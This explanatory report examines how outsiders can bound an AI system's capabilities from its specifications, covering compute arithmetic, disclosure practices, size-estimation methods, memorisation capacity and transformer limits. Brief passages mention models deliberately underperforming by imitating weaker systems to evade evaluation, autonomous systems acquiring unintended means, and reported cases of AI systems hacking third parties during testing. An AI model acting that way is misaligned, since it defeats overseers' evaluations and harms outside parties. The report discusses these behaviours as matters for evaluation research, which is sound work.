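# Bounding an AI System's Capabilities from Its Published Specifications

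## What does it mean to bound a system's capabilities from its specifications?

Bounding an AI system's capabilities from its specifications means working out, from a description of how the system was built and equipped, what it cannot do and what it can do at a minimum. A specification is any stated fact about how the system was built or equipped, such as the size of the model, the amount of computation used to train it, the text it learned from, its cameras and microphones, its chips, or the software tools it can call. Test results are not specifications, so a developer who writes that a model has 8 billion parameters is giving a specification, but one who writes that it answers 70% of the questions in an exam is not.

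The people who need such inferences are mostly outside the company that built the system. They include regulators, customers, academics and foreign governments, who often have little more than its description. Even the specialists whom developers invite to test a model have limited access, so this report counts anyone who cannot inspect the system directly as an outside party. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these specialists can often query a model but cannot examine its internals. They receive limited and often unverifiable information about the model, and they have days rather than weeks to test it. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

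The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it can perform them, but does not specify who is using the system. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper puts "tried" in quotation marks because it does not assume that models are agents. On this account, a model can have a capability despite failing under poor conditions, but a lucky or coincidental success does not show that it has one. For example, if a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. An outsider who worries about skilled users can treat a capability as something a system can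 do when someone competent tries to get the best out of it, even if it does not do so by default. Evaluators call that effort elicitation.

A bound also depends on where the system ends, because a limit that holds for the bare model may not hold for the product. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, count the parameters and source code as the model and everything beyond them, such as calls to other programs, as the system. Harding and Sharadin draw a similar line around the core mathematical function, but would treat sufficiently elaborate surrounding software as creating a new model.

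### The terms in a typical description

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Pretraining adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. Post-training, which does not affect pretraining loss, comes next and often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants during this stage.

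Some descriptions give two parameter counts, total and active. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing component sends each token through only a few of many blocks of parameters (the "experts"), so only a fraction of the total parameters are active for any one token.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the training took. A rule of thumb gives it from two published figures:

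training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Pretraining compute is therefore about six operations per parameter for each training token, not counting any later training. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the number of active parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, pretraining the example model would take about 3,800 A100s one week. It would take longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

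Running compute, also called inference or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to answer. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion operations. The total depends on how long the user lets the model work.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and predictions

A description usually fits many systems. Thousands of different models could have 8 billion parameters, for example. Let S be the set of all systems that fit the description, and let c(s) be the score that system s reaches on some task under the best elicitation. An upper bound u is the claim that c(s) ≤ u for every s in S. A lower bound l is the claim that c(s) ≥ l for every s in S. A point prediction is a weaker claim about the score that a typical member of S would reach, with a margin of error, so one exception does not refute it. It requires data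 on the systems people actually build, whereas a bound must also hold for unusual ones.

Every true fact a developer adds to the description shrinks S, so the bounds can only tighten. But a false fact may exclude the real system from S, and then neither bound is guaranteed to hold.

To rule out a capability, we need to know that the task requires some resource and that the system lacks it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyzes a case in which the resource is information. Suppose two inputs s and s′ produce the same internal signal, P(s) = P(s′). The system's behavior is a function of that signal, so it must treat both inputs alike and will fail any task that requires different answers for them. For example, a model that receives only captions cannot tell apart two photographs with the same caption, however well it reasons. Being able to tell the inputs apart is necessary for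 such a task but not sufficient. A program that copies its input back distinguishes every input from every other but can do nothing else.

Few proposed requirements are as solid as that. The claim that a task needs information that never reaches the system holds for every member of S. But the claim that no model this small has ever done the task describes only the past, and it stops being true once somebody finds a more efficient method. Much of the disagreement over what specifications can rule out is about which of these two kinds of requirement is being proposed.

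Showing that a system has a capability requires a sufficient condition, which specifications seldom supply. One exception is a system that passes every chess position to a strong chess program on the same machine, since it will play strong chess if the connection works. A more common argument is from precedent: another system with equal or smaller resources already does the task. The precedent shows that the resources are enough when used well, which refutes any upper bound that implies they are not. It does not show that this particular system does the task, because its developer may have used poor data or trained it badly. A lower bound therefore needs a further premise, either that the two developers did comparable work or that the two systems run the same parameters. A regulator who only wants to know whether a danger can be excluded may not need that premise.

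### Why a failed test leaves the question open

Testing a system is usually a better way to find a lower bound on its capabilities than working from its specifications. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that a success conclusively establishes a capability. That is slightly too strong, since a model can succeed by coincidence, as Harding and Sharadin point out (it may have memorised the answers), but careful test design can deal with much of this problem. Failures are harder to interpret because, Barnett and Thiergart argue, no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out the best a model can do. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that at first exploited only 5% of the memory bugs of one type in a security benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, which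 is software that provides tools, memory and repeated attempts. The model then exploited 71% of the bugs in a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

Recent models show the same effect when only the token budget changes. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of frontier models with increasing token limits. The models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow cybersecurity suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated that the longest tasks the best models complete 80% of the time would take a skilled human roughly 2 hours when the models have 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours when they have 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at the smaller budget would have recorded failures on tasks that the models could do with more tokens.

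Mahran's argument also covers models that hide what they can do. A system that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can always answer as a coarser system would, and no behavioural test can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The theorem shows that this is possible in principle, assuming the system can compute the imitation. It is not evidence that any given model is doing so.

Failed tests still give some evidence of a model's limits. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget, and a flat curve is some reason to think that more compute of the same sort would not help. Charnock and colleagues expect upper estimates to be more reliable when evaluators can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for human misuse, evaluators need only be better at elicitation than the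 attackers, but they doubt that current evaluators are. Each of these arguments for an upper bound depends on an assumption about the testers' skill or the model's cooperation that the test itself does not establish. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore advises providers to publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the conditions of elicitation.

Specifications are one possible source of the missing premise. A system that receives no images cannot see, however much effort the tester makes. Some safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) rely on this kind of inability.

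### How the inference breaks

An argument from specifications can go wrong because the description is false or incomplete, because the assumed link between specification and capability is mistaken or out of date, or because someone extended the system after it was accurately described.

A wrong description of a system can lead to a wrong bound, as with the training compute of Anthropic's Claude models, which outsiders had to estimate. In December 2026 the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate it. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anyone who had trusted the higher estimates and inferred that frontier ability requires more than 10²⁶ operations would have wrongly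 ruled out that ability in some of these models. However, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" is consistent with the strongest models having used more.

The relationships used to infer capabilities from specifications go out of date even when every published figure is right. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses that OpenAI had published for its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old line would have been badly wrong about loss within months, and inferring capability from loss adds further uncertainty. Heim and Koessler, who favour training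 compute as a first filter for regulators, cite estimates that enhancements after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They also accept that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. A capability ceiling inferred from compute using scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to loss, therefore needs a date.

A system's capabilities can also be extended after it is described. Project Naptime did this without altering GPT-4 Turbo's parameters, so a description of the model would have read the same before and after. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model acquires only through training. If the owner holds the parameters and can train them further, a capability's absence today is weak assurance that it will still be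 absent next month. A system might also overcome limits on its equipment itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) cautions that "it lacks the means" becomes harder to argue as systems grow more autonomous, because such a system could obtain the means without its deployer intending it. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) recounts disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing, which gives this caution some force.

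### An 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop

A text-only model with 8 billion parameters, running on a laptop with no network connection, can only guess the result of a football match that ended an hour ago. The result did not exist when training stopped, and the model has no way to look it up. It also cannot describe a photograph on the desk, because it accepts only text. Both conclusions hold for every system that fits this description, however it was trained.

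The bound is less certain for a week's worth of skilled programming. AISI finds that today's agents use billions of tokens on tasks of that length. If the laptop processes 20 tokens a second, it gets through about 1.7 million a day and would need about nineteen months for one billion. That looks like an upper bound on what the laptop can do, but it depends on a pattern that AISI measured in frontier models, and only on software and security tasks. AISI also expects that the number of tokens required may fall.

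The description doesn't show that the system lacks any resource it would need to solve a hard algebra problem that fits on one page, so an outsider can at most predict whether it will succeed from the scores of similar models. Summarising a page of English is easier to settle. Other models of this size already do it, so nobody can rule it out here. If the file on the laptop is an exact copy of one of those models and runs in the same way, then the ability to summarise a page is a firm lower bound on what the system can do.

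All of this assumes the description stays true. "No network" may mean the laptop has no radio, or only that somebody has switched it off. The owner can connect a phone, which makes the football result available. The owner can also install a second program that writes captions for pictures and passes them to the model. The combined system can then give some information about the photograph on the desk, but the model receives only the caption, so it cannot distinguish two photographs with the same caption.

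## What do developers disclose, and can outsiders trust the figures?

The short description of the laptop model gave its size, its inputs and its lack of a network connection, which was enough for the argument. Outsiders rarely learn that much about the strongest models, and what they do learn usually comes from the developer.

### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly study led from Stanford University, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. An outsider would want the details of training data and compute for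 almost any estimate of capability.

Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages do not cover the same companies or questions. Six companies appear in all three editions, and their order has nearly reversed. Meta and OpenAI dropped from first and second among the six in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. But some companies did publish less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments.

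Even a company near the top of this ranking can withhold basic figures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it published the model's prices, input types (text and images) and maximum input and output lengths (1 million and 128,000 tokens). *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture and training details as undisclosed. An outsider therefore lacks both numbers needed for the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens.

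*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) covers products built around models. It documents the design, capabilities and safety features of 30 AI agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It does not score the agents, and it finds that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. The previous edition covered 67 agents chosen by different criteria, so differences between the two editions do not establish a trend.

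Both indexes record whether a company has answered a question, not whether the answer is right. Tesla misstated the memory bandwidth of a computer in its cars, Google left a microphone out of the published specifications of a Nest home-security device, and an advertised context window can be longer than the text a model handles well. Even when a model's description is correct, a customer may be using a different model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites tests of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, in which 11 services gave answers whose statistics did not match the parameters Meta had released.

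### Estimating compute from chips and time

When a developer does not publish its training compute, outsiders often estimate it from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that the training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilisation is well below 1.

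Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, estimates the pretraining compute of the largest models of 2026. He infers the number of chips, 200,000 Nvidia H100s, from the electrical power he thinks a leading company can devote to pretraining, and he assumes that they run for three months at 40% utilisation. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, he starts from rumours of 20,000 to 25,000 older A100 chips and gets 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

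Errors in the four factors multiply. If the number of chips, the time and the utilisation could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 3.4. The fourth factor, peak speed, depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format will roughly double or halve the estimate, even if the other three factors are right.

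The same arithmetic can test figures that a developer has published. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives unusually full ones in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

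DeepSeek also states that pretraining took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. That is 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The H800's peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the chips ran at 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8 bits, which makes 17% the fairer figure. That is modest but believable for a large mixture-of-experts model, because the chips training such a model spend much of their time exchanging data.

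The stated training run could have been completed in the stated chip-hours. This test could have failed, because even with the chips running at their peak 8-bit speed, the run would need about 460,000 chip-hours, and a company that reported fewer would have contradicted itself.

But a larger run would also have passed. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, the same hours would yield 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the calculated figure. DeepSeek could also have understated the tokens and the hours together, and the ratio between them would look just as plausible. The parameter counts are more reliable because anyone can download the released model and count them, but the download doesn't reveal the number of training tokens or chip-hours. DeepSeek says that its total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out the training of the separate reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek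 used in post-training.

### Estimating size from price and speed

A closed model's parameter count affects what customers pay and how fast they get answers. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 500 seconds of chip time, or 28 cents, to process a million input tokens. An outsider can reverse this calculation to estimate the number of active parameters from the price. If the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and keeps 70 cents as gross margin, the remaining 30 cents would cover the chip time for about 108 billion active parameters. If it keeps only 40 cents, the estimate doubles to 216 billion. Providers seldom publish the margin on a particular model, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about that margin.

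Output speed limits the total number of parameters, because the chips must read the model from memory as they generate text. Nesov calculates this limit for a service producing 80 tokens a second on Nvidia's GB200 racks. He assumes that a common shortcut, drafting several tokens at once, triples the speed. Each pass through the model can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds, and a rack needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory. After allowing for the memory that stores users' conversations, he finds that the model can occupy at most two racks in sequence. If half of their memory is used for 4-bit parameters, two racks can hold about 27 trillion parameters.

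That is an upper bound on size if the outsider knows the hardware and the number format. The bound is also loose, since Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026 is about 10 trillion. An outsider can infer even less from slow output, since a provider may run a small model slowly to serve more customers on each chip. Li estimates that such methods are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because outsiders cannot see the hardware, how customers' requests are grouped, or other details of the service.

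### Estimating size from what a model remembers

Li instead measures how many obscure facts a model knows. Unlike the answer to an algebra problem, which a model can often work out, the year a minor museum opened has to be stored. Storing that year takes about 9 bits even if the range is narrowed to 1500 to 2025, because about 500 possibilities remain. Earlier experiments suggest that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so knowing more facts requires more parameters, however good the training method.

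The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly for the two easiest tiers, because a language model cannot write questions about facts it does not know. For the harder tiers, Li drew 557 questions from the public database Wikidata and 345 from records of computer scientists' publications. To answer a question based on publication records, a model must give the researcher's field and one checkable fact, such as the title of a paper. A plausible guess at the field alone earns no credit. Li left out AI researchers, whose work is probably overrepresented in training data, and people whose names are easily confused. After these and other filters, 1,311 questions remained.

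Li then fitted a straight line relating the share of correct answers to the logarithm of the parameter count for 93 models of known size, from 19 developers and ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in log size (R² = 0.910). Li tested its predictions by leaving out each model in turn, refitting the line and estimating the missing size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of estimates within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters it runs from about 330 billion to 3 trillion.

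For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts recall better than active parameter count does (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This makes sense because a block of parameters can store facts even if most tokens never pass through it. However, 0.67 is well below the headline R² of 0.910, and many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design.

The storage argument gives a strict lower bound on size, but the bound is too low to be of much use. If each of the 1,400 answers took 9 bits and each parameter held 2, a model would need only about 6,300 parameters to store them all. More useful estimates treat the questions as a sample of everything a model has memorized and compare its score with those of models of known size. The result is a point prediction with a margin of error, and it assumes that the unknown model was trained on similar text. The estimate would be too low if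 the developer had filtered trivia out of the training data, and too high if the service searched the web without disclosing it. Li also dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which may make the fit look somewhat better than it would on unselected questions. Because some models decline to answer questions about people, Li treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

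One result suggests that the method, calibrated on last year's models, will still work on this year's, at least for factual recall. The number of parameters needed for a given level of reasoning and similar skills has been falling, and according to one published trend (the "Densing Law") it halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall had followed that trend, scores at a given model size would have risen by 0.0129 a month on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found a rise of 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

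Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, takes the opposite approach and uses texts that appear many times in nearly every model's training data. The tester gives a model fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and counts how often it predicts the next word correctly. Larger models tend to do better. Using famous texts is meant to hold exposure constant, so that differences in accuracy reflect size more than the developer's choice of data. Nikolić combines the accuracy on many texts and fragment lengths into a single index, then fits an exponential curve that predicts parameter count from the index. A separate statistical test compares pairs of models to determine which is larger. Each method gives a lower bound on the parameter count, and the final estimate is the higher of the two.

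The curve fit the 19 calibration models, none of them mixtures of experts, with an R² of 0.95. This does not show that it is more accurate than Li's method, because the two studies used different models and Li's had to cover many more. The more informative test used 16 mixture-of-experts models outside the calibration set, and the estimated lower bound was below the true size for all of them. This result is encouraging, but a method that failed one time in ten would still have almost a one-in-five chance of getting all 16 right. Nikolić also assumes that the developer is not trying to distort the signal.

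Li's method is more useful to an outsider estimating roughly how large a closed model is, because it gives both an upper and a lower bound. Nikolić's is better suited to checking a developer's claim that a model is small. Neither gives training compute. A model with 1 trillion total parameters might have 125 billion active parameters (one in eight) or 33 billion (one in thirty), and training on the same number of tokens would take almost four times as much compute in the first case.

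Using these size estimates to judge capability is partly circular. They are based on how well the model recalls facts, so an outsider who uses them to predict recall learns nothing new. They can still help in predicting other abilities or checking a developer's statement. Li's questions can also provide evidence that a new product runs the same model as one whose abilities are already known, a premise that a lower bound often needs. Two models that give the same wrong answers to questions about rare facts probably share parameters or ancestry.

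### Anthropic's statement about its training compute

In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates with a developer's own figures. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification on social media. Outside estimates often cover only pretraining, so the gap would be even wider if both counts covered the same training.

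Some published figures were ten times higher. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading frontier models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Nesov's figure for the largest models of the year is similar, at 1.3 × 10²⁷. Neither directly contradicts Anthropic's statement that most of its own models were below 10²⁶, because both concern the largest runs in the industry. Anthropic did not say which of its models were below that level or give a figure for any of them.

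Nesov had also made a more specific guess, 3 × 10²⁶ for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series. Anthropic's statement does not settle whether that was wrong, but he took it as a reason to revise. In his reply to backslashN, he lowered the number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion and the number of training tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60. Putting both pairs into the formula shows how much this matters:

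6 × (650 × 10⁹) × (120 × 650 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

6 × (450 × 10⁹) × (60 × 450 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

The estimate fell by a factor of four because he changed two hardware assumptions. He assumed 25,000 H100s' worth of training instead of 50,000, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and each change halved the estimate. He also had to assume that Anthropic serves the model less efficiently, since otherwise a smaller model would not fit its price. Both the old and the new assumptions are consistent with one another and with the price. Agreement between several indirect clues is therefore weaker evidence than it looks when the estimator can adjust each of them.

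A company's total spending on computing is weak evidence of the size of the training run behind a particular model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s, using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest can go on serving customers, experiments and unsuccessful runs. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but 机器之心 reports his view that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations.

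It is fair to question the statement because Anthropic has an interest in the subject. Since June 2026, it has argued that rules for large developers should apply from 10²⁵ operations, and the news that frontier models fall below 10²⁶ supports its case. Still, there is no strong reason to think the statement is false, since employees and future auditors could expose it if it were.

 But without parameter counts, tokens or chip-hours for any model, outsiders cannot repeat the kind of check that DeepSeek's figures allow.

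### Overestimates and underestimates

Whether an error in estimating training compute is dangerous depends on how the outsider uses the estimate. Suppose a regulator uses it to infer a ceiling on what a particular model can do. An overestimate sets the ceiling too high, and the regulator worries about abilities the model lacks. If the estimate is too low, the regulator may rule out an ability the model has.

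The effects reverse when people use the model to estimate what others would need to match it. If they believe that a capable model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it really took 10²⁶, they will conclude that no one can match it with less. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a three-month run needs about 95,000 H100s to perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations and about 32,000 to perform 10²⁶. Inspectors who looked only for clusters of 95,000 would miss many smaller ones that were sufficient. An underestimate would instead lead them to watch clusters too small to train such a model.

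Anthropic's statement mostly exposes errors of this second sort, because outsiders had been using frontier models to judge how much compute frontier ability requires. backslashN calls the statement bad news for proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, which could still be above 10²⁶ FLOP for the strongest models.

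An outsider can guard against both errors by using a range for each estimate and taking the end that works against the conclusion. To rule out an ability in a particular model, an outsider would compare the highest plausible figure for that model's compute with the lowest plausible figure for the models that already have the ability. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the ranges would stop overlapping only once the model's central estimate fell to a ninth of the estimate for those models. Even then, a better training method could make up for the lower compute.

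## What can parameter count and architecture rule out?

A model's parameter count limits how much the model can store. Parameter count and architecture together place a much weaker limit on how hard a problem the model can solve.

### How much a model can store

The strict limit on storage comes from counting. A file of B bits can be in at most 2^B different states. Suppose a model has to reproduce n unrelated facts, each with D equally likely values. There are Dⁿ possible lists of facts, and the file needs a different state for each of them, so

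n × log₂ D ≤ B

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. No training method can make it store a list of 2 billion random 128-bit passwords, which takes up 32 gigabytes.

Trained models store far less than this. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the text contained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries about 16 bits, a university drawn from 300 carries about 8, and a whole biography carries about 48, not counting the name. The researchers used each trained model's errors to calculate the fewest bits any model would need to do as well, then divided by the number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits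 per parameter for models of many shapes and sizes when each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each had appeared 100 times.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on meaningless strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern that a model could learn. A model that has memorised a string gives it a high probability, so the string can be encoded in far fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored. As the researchers added strings, the total saved rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. Moving from 16 to 32 bits doubled the size of the model file but increased what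 it stored by only about 9%. The figure usually quoted is 3.6 bits per parameter.

Neither figure is a strict ceiling. Training may not find the best use of the parameters, so Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a lower bound on capacity, though elsewhere in the same paper they call it a clear upper bound. The results also vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels that gave only 0.78 bits per parameter, and cautions that its observed maxima are not upper bounds for the architecture. The file size gives outsiders a safe bound, while the measured figures are better treated as predictions for models trained in the usual way.

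For the 8-billion-parameter model, 3.6 bits per parameter gives a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, it would be 2 gigabytes. The laptop's owner may well have compressed the parameters to save memory, which can reduce capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits with a common method cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter, which would leave 0.7 gigabytes.

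An outsider should compare the 3.6 gigabytes with the compressed size of a text collection. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, or roughly 27 gigabytes of plain text. Because English is very repetitive, strong language models can compress it to about one bit per character, which brings Wikipedia down to about 3.4 gigabytes. An outsider who used the uncompressed size would wrongly conclude that the model could not hold it. Storing the facts without the exact wording takes even less space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which at 2 bits per parameter would fit in a model of 7 billion parameters.

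That estimate is rough, and others imply that a model needs far more parameters to store facts. Li cites a calculation that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters, with 100 passes through the data. The two estimates concern different collections and different amounts of training, but they differ by more than a hundredfold. A claim that a model is too small to know some field therefore needs a count of the facts in that field.

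The conclusion is clearer for a model's whole training set. Morris and colleagues consider a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. (At about four characters per token, the raw text would be nearer 60 terabytes, so 7 is more plausible as a compressed size.) Seven terabytes is about 1,900 times the model's estimated capacity, so the model cannot have memorised more than a tiny part of its training data, though it may still have memorised any particular page.

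Which part of its training data a model retains depends on how it was trained. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, and the models' capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a marker in front of the useful text, similar to a web address that identifies its source, that capacity fell by only a factor of 2. So spare capacity is not evidence that a model knows a given fact.

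Everything above applies only to facts stored in the parameters. A model that can multiply can work out 2¹⁰⁰ without having stored it, and a model can read a train timetable in its prompt or find one with a search tool. The bound also doesn't limit reasoning, because a short method, such as the paragraph of rules needed for long division, can answer an unlimited number of questions.

### What one pass can compute

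A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes text in layers. In each layer, the model uses attention to gather information for each token from other positions in the text, then transforms it with a small network. The model processes all positions in a layer in parallel. A longer input adds computation to each layer but does not add layers, so the chain of operations that depend on one another does not get longer.

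Complexity theorists describe such computations as circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n (such as n² or n³). The gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, and can check whether most of their inputs are 1. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that each number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to identify any position in the input. Under that assumption, a circuit of fixed depth can compute the sums and averages in one transformer layer, so a fixed number of layers also needs only a circuit of fixed depth.

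The theorem holds for any parameter values, so no amount of training gets around it. It is less certain which problems the theorem excludes. Merrill and Sabharwal's list includes solving systems of linear equations, checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and planning in its general form. Planning is provably out of reach, but the exclusion of every other item depends on an unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than some class that contains it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even shown that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. Nearly everyone expects that the two classes differ.

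The limits also depend on the details of the formal model. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that if the numbers keep a fixed length as the input grows, the transformer falls into a still weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits cannot reliably determine whether most of their input bits are 1. With unlimited precision and unlimited steps, a transformer can simulate any computer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists other choices that change the results, including the type of attention and how the model encodes positions. An outsider should therefore check that the transformer in a theorem resembles the one in the description.

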